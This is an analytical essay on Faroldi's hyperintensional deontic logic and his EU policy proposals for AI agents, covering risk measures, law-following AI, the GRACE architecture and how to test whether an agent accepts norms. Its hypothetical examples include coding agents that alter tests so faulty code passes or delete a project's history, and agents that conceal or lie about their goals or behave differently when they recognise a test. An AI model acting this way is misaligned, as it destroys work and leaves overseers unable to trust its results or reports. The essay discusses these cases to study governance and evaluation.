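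Truthmakers give Faroldi a good answer here. Any act of drawing a square is an act of drawing a regular quadrilateral, so the two descriptions have the same exact truthmakers and he can allow the swap. Belief doesn't allow it, because a child may believe that a figure is a square without believing that it is a regular quadrilateral. Glavaničová (2019), in *Hyperintensionality of Deontic Modals*, argues for the same thesis as Faroldi from an analogy between duty and knowledge or belief. Faroldi doesn't need this analogy and is probably better off without it.

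Svoboda also points out that if Jim ought to visit all his cousins, and Tim is one of them, Jim ought to visit Tim. He puts the whole rule inside the obligation: it ought to be that, for every person, if that person is Jim's cousin, Jim visits them. The fact that Tim is a cousin is then outside the obligation, and a hyperintensional logic can't easily use it there. But we can also read the rule as "for every person, if that person is Jim's cousin, Jim ought to visit them". The conclusion then follows by ordinary logic, without replacing anything inside an "ought".

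Faroldi's 2019 system can't express this reading, because it treats whole sentences as units and has no way to write "every cousin". In his doctoral thesis, *A Hyperintensional Approach To Normativity* (2017), he suggests an extension that could. So he can answer Svoboda in principle, but he still needs a worked-out logic that preserves these everyday inferences.

Svoboda also objects that Faroldi argues about sentences that guide action but then builds a logic for sentences that are true or false. Faroldi invites sceptics to substitute some other value for truth. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because his formulas freely join "ought" sentences to factual ones, which only makes sense if both are the same kind of statement.

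### Giving each duty a reason

In *A hyperintensional logical framework for deontic reasons* (2019), Faroldi and Tudor Protopopescu also claim that a reason for one proposition need not be a reason for a logically equivalent one. This is easier to accept than the claim about "ought", because a reason has to be relevant to what it supports. Anna's promise is a reason for her to post the letter, but hardly a reason for her to post the letter and either sneeze or not sneeze, even though the two are equivalent.

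The formal tool is justification logic, which logicians first developed to reason about mathematical proofs. In place of OA it has t:A, "A is obligatory because of reason t". Reasons combine in two main ways:

- *Application*: if s is a reason for A → B, and t is a reason for A, then s·t is a reason for B.
- *Sum*: if s or t is a reason for A, then s + t is a reason for A.

The logician also lists the logical axioms that have a reason of their own, in what is called the constant specification. Suppose t is Anna's promise, so that t:p. Deriving "post or burn" requires a reason c for the logical truth p → (p ∨ q), and application then gives (c·t):(p ∨ q). If the list includes no such reason, the derivation stops. Even if it includes one, the new duty comes from c·t, a different reason from the promise alone.

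This gives the logician a lot of control, perhaps too much. Leaving an axiom off the list can block Ross's conclusion, but something outside the logic has to justify the omission. The 2019 solution also had a technical drawback, which Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues acknowledge in *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023). With the models then in use, the logic was complete (able to prove every formula that holds in all the models) only if every axiom had a reason. Shortening the list to avoid Ross's paradox therefore destroyed completeness. In the 2023 paper, they restore it with new models that work for any list.

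### Impossible duties and conflicting duties

The same paper separates two principles that standard deontic logic treats as equivalent. The first is that there are no impossible duties, ¬O⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The second is that duties never conflict, ¬(OA ∧ O¬A). In the standard system, conflicting duties together imply the impossible duty O(A ∧ ¬A), which in turn implies every other duty, including conflicting ones. Faroldi and colleagues find this equivalence philosophically dubious. A duty to do the impossible arguably defeats itself, whereas two promises can easily create conflicting duties.

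With explicit reasons, the first principle becomes ¬(t:⊥), meaning that no reason supports a contradiction. The second becomes ¬(t:A ∧ t:¬A), meaning that no single reason supports both an act and its omission. The second no longer guarantees the first, because deriving a conflict from t:⊥ requires reasons for ⊥ → P and ⊥ → ¬P, which the constant specification may not provide.

If s is Anna's promise to attend the party and t is her promise to stay away, her situation is s:A together with t:¬A. These seem consistent because the reasons are different, but the sum s + t would support both A and ¬A, which the second principle forbids. Faroldi and colleagues therefore drop the sum operation, which makes Anna's promises consistent.

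That version of the logic, however, no longer rules out impossible duties. It would be natural to allow Anna's conflict and still ban duties to do the impossible, but adding the ban makes the conflict inconsistent again, because ¬A is defined as A → ⊥, and applying t to s gives (t·s):⊥. Faroldi and colleagues point out that this depends on the choice of basic symbols. If negation is basic and the list of axioms with reasons is incomplete, the ban need not exclude conflicts. It is a little awkward for a theory of obligation that whether the ban excludes conflicts should depend on notation.

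An older system by the logician Brian Chellas reaches the natural position more simply, by not combining separate duties into one. But it keeps the rule that leads to Ross's conclusion, and its formulas don't identify the source of each duty. In a justification logic, one can see which promise requires what, and could then rank the promises to settle the conflict.

### Can reasons be weighed?

Ranking promises seems to presuppose that reasons have weights. In his thesis, Faroldi claims to prove that they have none, or at least no numerical ones. He argues that the scale of normative reasons, if there is one, is not a ratio, interval or ordinal scale, as measurement theory defines them. On a ratio scale, such as kilograms, one can add amounts and say that one is twice another. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one can compare only differences. On an ordinal scale, such as places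 in a race, only the order counts.

Two reasons for doing something can together be a reason against it. For example, Anna might have a reason to go to a party if either of two friends is there, but if the friends always quarrel, she has a reason to stay at home when both are. Faroldi's formal argument doesn't depend on such cases. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the argument supports particularism, the view in ethics that a consideration can count differently in different situations.

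Denying that reasons have even an ordinal scale is compatible with ranking promises if the ranking is partial. An ordinal scale must place every reason, whereas a judge could rank a promise to a dying parent above a promise to a colleague and leave many other pairs unranked. The sum operation is also compatible with the denial, because s + t supports whatever s or t supports but has no greater weight than either.

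Faroldi's 2023 paper on aggregating reasons is mainly about subtraction, the reverse of aggregation. He distinguishes subtracting a reason's strength from subtracting its content and gives a precise account of the second. If "it is cold and wet" is a reason to take a coat, subtracting the content "it is wet" leaves "it is cold". This requires no numbers, but a person with reasons on both sides still has to decide between them.

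"Partial Reasons", published in 2024, deals with considerations that favour something but can't individually establish an obligation. A will that needs two witnesses could illustrate this, since one signature counts in favour of carrying it out but isn't enough. Philosophers might describe the signature as a *pro tanto* reason, one that has some force but can lose to stronger reasons. Faroldi argues that this is a mistake. In the example, nothing outweighs the single signature, but a second one is needed. He also denies that partial reasons are just parts of larger reasons.

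In *The Structure of Reasons* (2025) he develops these ideas into a general theory, "reason structuralism". He defends it abductively, as he did hyperintensionality, by arguing that it is simpler, more economical and better at explaining than its competitors. He also says it is ontologically neutral, so people who disagree about whether reasons are, for example, facts or mental states should be able to accept it. This neutrality isn't evidence that the theory is true, so the case for it rests mainly on its explanations.

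### Rules with exceptions

Most moral and legal rules hold only in general. People ought to keep their promises, but breaking a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital doesn't refute the rule. In a 2026 article subtitled "a programmatic sketch", Faroldi treats such rules as products of generic reasoning. He had already written about precedent in common law, where a court's decision in one dispute can guide decisions in many later ones.

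He finds the same pattern in science, where biologists study one model organism to learn about many species, and in mathematics, where a proof about one arbitrary triangle applies to all triangles. The mathematical case fits least well, because a theorem about triangles has no exceptions, while a legal rule drawn from a precedent may have many. It isn't obvious that one logic can cover both. The logic will have to account for what makes a case significant enough to support a rule, and how many exceptions a rule can have and still hold. Faroldi announced the kick-off event of his project on the subject for May 2026.

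## What does he propose for AI agents instead?

Faroldi's alternative depends on how much freedom an agent has. If a company confines an agent to a narrow setting, he thinks an assessor can still measure its risk from its behavior there, without relying on an intended purpose. If the agent is general, he wants regulators to treat it more like a person and address norms to it. He sets out both paths in the 2026 policy brief and considers them complementary. The second path also determines which agents anyone may deploy.

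### Measuring a bounded agent

His examples of bounded agents are a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol and a coding agent in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. On this view, risk depends on both the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, and its environment. The same policy may be harmless in a sandbox but dangerous on a bank's live server.

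Faroldi describes two measures in words. To write them as formulas, let π be the agent's policy, π* the policy of an ideally aligned agent, and e the environment. A trajectory is one complete run, with everything the agent does and everything that happens as a result. The assessor gives each trajectory a score, and V(π, e) is the average score the policy earns. The first measure is the expected gap between ideal and actual performance:

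Gap(π, e) = V(π*, e) − V(π, e)

The second uses constraints, such as avoiding certain states, taking only permitted actions and not deceiving anyone. If wᵢ says how serious it is to break constraint i, then:

Violations(π, e) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(the agent breaks constraint i)

With every weight set to 1, this is the expected number of constraints the agent breaks.

Some invented numbers show how the measures behave. Suppose three coding agents fix bugs in a sandbox, where an ideal run scores 100.

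- Agent A writes slightly clumsy code and scores 99 every time. Its gap is 1.
- Agent B scores 100 in 999 runs out of 1,000, but in the remaining run it deletes the project's entire history and scores −900. Its average is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 900 = 99, so its gap is also 1.
- Agent C alters the tests in one run out of ten so that faulty code passes. It scores 90 in those runs and 100 in the rest, which again gives a gap of 1.

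Most people would much rather employ A than B, but only the second measure distinguishes them. If deleting the history has a weight of 1,000 and altering a test a weight of 10, A scores 0 and B scores 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. The two measures therefore aren't equivalent, although Faroldi says they are. But C also scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, so even the second measure doesn't distinguish a frequent small offence from a rare disaster.

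The obvious remedy is to set a separate limit for each constraint instead of adding them up. A regulator might tolerate altered tests in one run out of a hundred and deleted histories in one out of a million. Testing the second limit takes a lot of runs. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs still has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and for a limit of one in a million the equivalent is three million runs. That may be feasible for software in a sandbox, but hardly for a triage assistant with real patients. In a sandbox it would also be simpler to remove the agent's permission to delete anything.

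### Beliefs and goals

In an abstract for a conference on agentic AI, "Risk for AI Agents", Faroldi connects the first measure to the usual notion of risk. The abstract, in FAU's *Agentic AI*, divides an agent into an epistemic component, its beliefs about the world, and a bouletic component, its goals. The beliefs serve as a proxy for the probability of harm. The goals help to define severity, as a deviation from the course an aligned agent would take. One way to write this is:

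Risk = Σ P_b(τ) × [V(π*, e) − v(τ)]

The sum runs over all trajectories τ. P_b(τ) is the probability the agent assigns to τ, and v(τ) is the trajectory's score. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, the formula gives exactly the gap. He plans to make the idea precise for Markovian agents, where the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

But dangerous agents often have false beliefs. If agent B deletes the history because it is certain that a backup exists, it assigns zero probability to losing the data, so that loss adds nothing to the sum. An assessor must therefore use the real frequencies, or at least check the agent's beliefs against them. The scores can't come from the agent's own goals either, since a thoroughly misaligned agent might achieve those perfectly.

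*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that manage investments, separates these sources of error more finely. Besides having wrong beliefs, an agent can make bad forecasts from accurate beliefs, choose badly given its forecasts, or maximise a utility function that leaves out something its owners care about, such as their reputation. The error in its choices, or policy error, is the difference between the action it takes and the best one, which is close to Faroldi's gap. But "best" means best according to the assumed utility function, so an agent could have no policy error and still pursue the wrong thing.

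Faroldi's abstract focuses mainly on partially aligned agents, the large class between perfect alignment and open misalignment. He says their risk becomes measurable if someone can specify the aligned policy, even counterfactually. In the brief, he explains that this condition is restrictive because the evaluator must either know the best policy in advance or be able to estimate how often the agent will break its constraints. He thinks neither is possible for truly general agents.

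### Norms for general agents

The law doesn't assign human beings an intended purpose and then list their foreseeable misuses. It tells them what they must and mustn't do, on the assumption that they can understand this, treat it as a reason and answer for violations. Faroldi says this is possible because humans meet three conditions, and that sufficiently general AI agents meet them too:

1. They respond to normative reasons and not merely to incentives.
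2. They are so unpredictable that no finite set of physical constraints can govern everything they might do.
3. They are so opaque that observation alone can't reliably distinguish accepting a norm from merely complying with it.

The first matters most, and he says that AI agents meet it "by construction if properly designed". That makes it a goal for engineers rather than a description of the assistants now on sale. Graff, in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a doctoral thesis accepted at Utrecht in March 2026, doubts that anyone can reach this goal for general systems. Graff argues that present and foreseeable AI systems have no moral reasons of their own because they don't share the human form of life. They might still react to the morally relevant features of a situation, but noticing these takes a skill that nobody has managed to write down as rules. Graff concludes that such systems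 may be feasible in limited domains but we can't trust them across a wide range of situations. If that is right, reason-responsiveness is most achievable for bounded agents, which Faroldi's first path already covers.

Law may be easier for an AI agent to follow than morality. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* point out that legal prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral injunctions, and that the law has established procedures for settling what it means. These advantages help more with a ban on unlicensed copying than with a duty to take reasonable care, which requires the agent to notice what a careful person would notice.

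The second condition is too strong as Faroldi states it, because one constraint can rule out an unlimited number of actions. For example, an agent on a computer without a network connection can't send any email, whatever its contents. He needs only the weaker claim that no set of physical constraints makes a general agent safe while leaving it useful. That claim is plausible for an assistant whose job is to deal with the outside world.

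Unpredictability and opacity explain why other methods fail, but not why norms would work. Faroldi argues by elimination that because neither physical restraint nor product-style assessment is adequate on its own, normative governance "is what remains". But a company could combine several inadequate methods, or a regulator could refuse to allow the agent. He accepts the second option elsewhere in the brief, where he says regulators could restrict agents to narrow settings.

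### Obeying the law for a reason

Faroldi draws the content of the norms from law-following AI, a proposal by four legal scholars. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, and so will be able to do things that would be crimes if a human did them. A workshop on the idea, held in Cambridge in August 2025, defined law-following agents as those designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. Under the accompanying policy, governments would require this design in certain settings. The agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons.

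An agent could satisfy that definition by refusing, whatever its motive. O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* goes further and describes an AI that is motivated to obey the law whether or not the person it works for wants it to. Faroldi goes further still and wants agents to internalise legal norms as genuine reasons for action, rather than treat them as drawbacks to weigh against expected gains.

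He says this requires separating evaluative from technical information in the reward function, the rule that gives a learning agent a number for how well it did. Suppose a coding agent gets 10 points for finishing a feature and loses 4 if it copies code without a licence. A run with unlicensed code earns 6 points, the same as a run without it that loses 4 points for being late. The agent can't tell from the number alone that one run was wrong and the other was slow. And if copying brings a speed bonus of 5, it earns 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 points, which beats the 10 for finishing the feature without copying. With separate signals, the agent would learn that the feature is worth 10 and that the copying wasn't permitted.

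Independent work supports this. Researchers writing on AIhub showed that in some scenarios a learning agent will either ignore a norm or keep putting off compliance, no matter which rewards its designers choose. Their solution punishes violations, inspired by an old idea in deontic logic that an obligation is a rule whose violation triggers a sanction. But the agent can still weigh the punishment against other rewards, which is what Faroldi wants to avoid, and designers still have to tune the rewards by trial and error.

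Once the signals are separate, the agent needs a way to combine them. In the programme of DFKI's June workshop, *Normative Reasons & AI* (2026), Benoit Alcaraz mentions two approaches, lexicographic and balancing. A lexicographic agent always puts the norm first, so it would give up any amount of useful work to avoid the slightest chance of a trivial violation, much as an infinite loss outweighs every finite one. Balancing avoids this by weighing norms against results, but then a large enough gain can again outweigh any norm. Faroldi doesn't choose between them in the brief.

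His article "Reasons-based artificial agents" appeared online in *AI and Ethics* in December 2025. In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, he motivates the research by arguing that good conduct isn't enough to show that a system is aligned, because a system that has learned the wrong goal, or is hiding one, may behave well for a while. He argues that reasons would ensure that an agent acts in a certain way because it *intends* to.

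Intention alone wouldn't make the agent responsible. Faroldi made this point with the example of simple animals in a talk summarised by Fondazione Bassetti. He considered whether responsibility might also require a certain level of complexity or a normative element. Responding to reasons would be a natural candidate for the latter. For now, he leaves who pays for an agent's harms to liability law, and he lists compulsory insurance and a backstop duty on developers among the options to study.

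### How much of his logic is in these proposals

In the same profile, Faroldi says his work on putting normative reasons into reinforcement learning builds on his years of research on deontic logic, formal ethics and formal approaches to reasons. He doesn't say there which results from that research he uses.

The brief keeps the concepts of obligation and normative reason but uses none of his formal logic. It doesn't mention hyperintensionality, truthmakers or formulas like t:A, and it cites no papers on logic. The two risk measures don't depend on his view that equivalent duties can differ. The constraint measure even treats equivalent constraints as interchangeable, because logically equivalent conditions always have the same probability. Someone could therefore accept or reject both paths regardless of what they think of his 2019 book.

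### An architecture that reasons explicitly

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues in Germany have built something closer to a working system, using a different logic. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) separates moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals by using three modules. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, picks the most useful action within those limits. A guard then checks the chosen action and blocks it if it falls outside them.

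The moral module uses the philosopher John Horty's logic of defaults. A default has the form "if P, that is a reason to do A", and some defaults take priority over others. When the system gets something wrong, a human adviser or a committee explains what it should have done and why, and the module adds this to its reasons.

Their example is an AI therapist. At first it has a default to protect sensitive data and a stronger one to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient then writes that they are going to a park to hurt themselves. Only the privacy default applies, because it protects the patient's location, so the system does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm, and the module adds a third default, which outranks privacy. In a later version, the patient also asks the system not to intervene. Nobody has ranked the new default against the patient's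 wishes, so the moral module permits either course and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. If that module decides to call for help, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

This result is awkward because the hardest moral choice in the example is left to the part of the system built to pursue goals. The adviser could rank the two defaults later, but only after someone notices the gap. The guard must also determine whether a particular action, such as dialling a number, is of a permitted type, which Jahn and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult when the effects are uncertain.

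So far there are two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and the group is developing a full version. The group still has to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and how reliably the system follows its norms in new situations.

GRACE achieves Faroldi's separation differently. He wants to separate the two kinds of information in the reward, so that the agent itself learns to act on reasons. Jahn and colleagues put the reasons in a module that people can read and correct, and the agent inside GRACE need not accept any of them. They take an "as-if" approach to moral agency, without claiming that the contained system is a moral agent. This clearly helps regulators, because an inspector can read the defaults. But the defaults explain only why the system allowed an action, and the agent may have chosen it for quite different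 reasons.

### Telling acceptance from compliance

Faroldi's third condition creates a problem for his proposal. He wants agents that accept norms, but he also says that observation can't reliably distinguish acceptance from compliance. A developer who claimed to have built such an agent therefore couldn't reliably prove it from the agent's behaviour. Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises a similar worry in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, that law-following AI may reward a simulation of lawfulness.

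An examiner can also test the agent rather than only watch it. For the coding agent and its licence rule, the examiner could raise the bonus for copying from 5 points to 50 and then to 5,000. An agent that weighs the rule against the bonus should break it once the bonus is large enough. The examiner could also remove the reason for the rule by showing the agent that the copyright holder has given permission. An agent that responds to the reason should now copy the code, while one that has only learned to avoid copying will still refuse. These tests distinguish three kinds of agent that behave identically in ordinary use, but they fail if the agent recognises the test and changes its behaviour to pass.

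Asking the agent what it thinks is even less reliable. An agent that hides its goals can also lie about them, and one that honestly calls an action wrong may still do it.

The remaining option is to look inside the network. At the workshop in June, Levin Hornischer presented a method, developed with Hannes Leitgeb, that calculates how strongly the activity of an artificial neuron supports a proposition, such as that a picture shows the digit 2 or that a text is negative. But these are reasons for *believing* something about the input, and a network could clearly represent "this is illegal" and use that information to avoid getting caught. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) also argues that existing methods for explaining black-box models can't answer normative why-questions about a decision and are better suited to giving causal explanations.

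Faroldi could drop his demand that AI agents accept the law, but he has good reason to want more than compliance. Courts don't normally ask whether a driver who stopped at a red light respects the law or fears a fine. That works because most drivers can do only limited damage before someone stops them, and because fines and prison deter people. It is unclear what would deter an AI agent, and a powerful one might need to break the law only once to do serious damage. Still, the regulator would have to settle for evidence that an agent obeys the law even when it would gain by breaking it and nobody seems to be watching.

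### The four recommendations

This difficulty affects only some of his recommendations to the EU. The first two don't depend on acceptance. He asks the EU's AI Office to commission an independent study of whether the Act's risk-management duties can work for agents already on the market. He also wants technical standards to include a separate track for agents, based on the probability that they break defined constraints.

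The third recommendation is to revise the Code of Practice to distinguish tool-like systems from agents. For agents, the revised Code would require or encourage testing of whole sequences of actions, internal audits for goal drift, and designs that make them responsive to norms. Developers can already test sequences of actions, but an inspector would have no settled way to check whether an agent is responsive to norms. The fourth recommendation is a study of the legal framework that general agents would need, including when a legal obligation can meaningfully apply to an AI agent and who is liable for the harm it causes.
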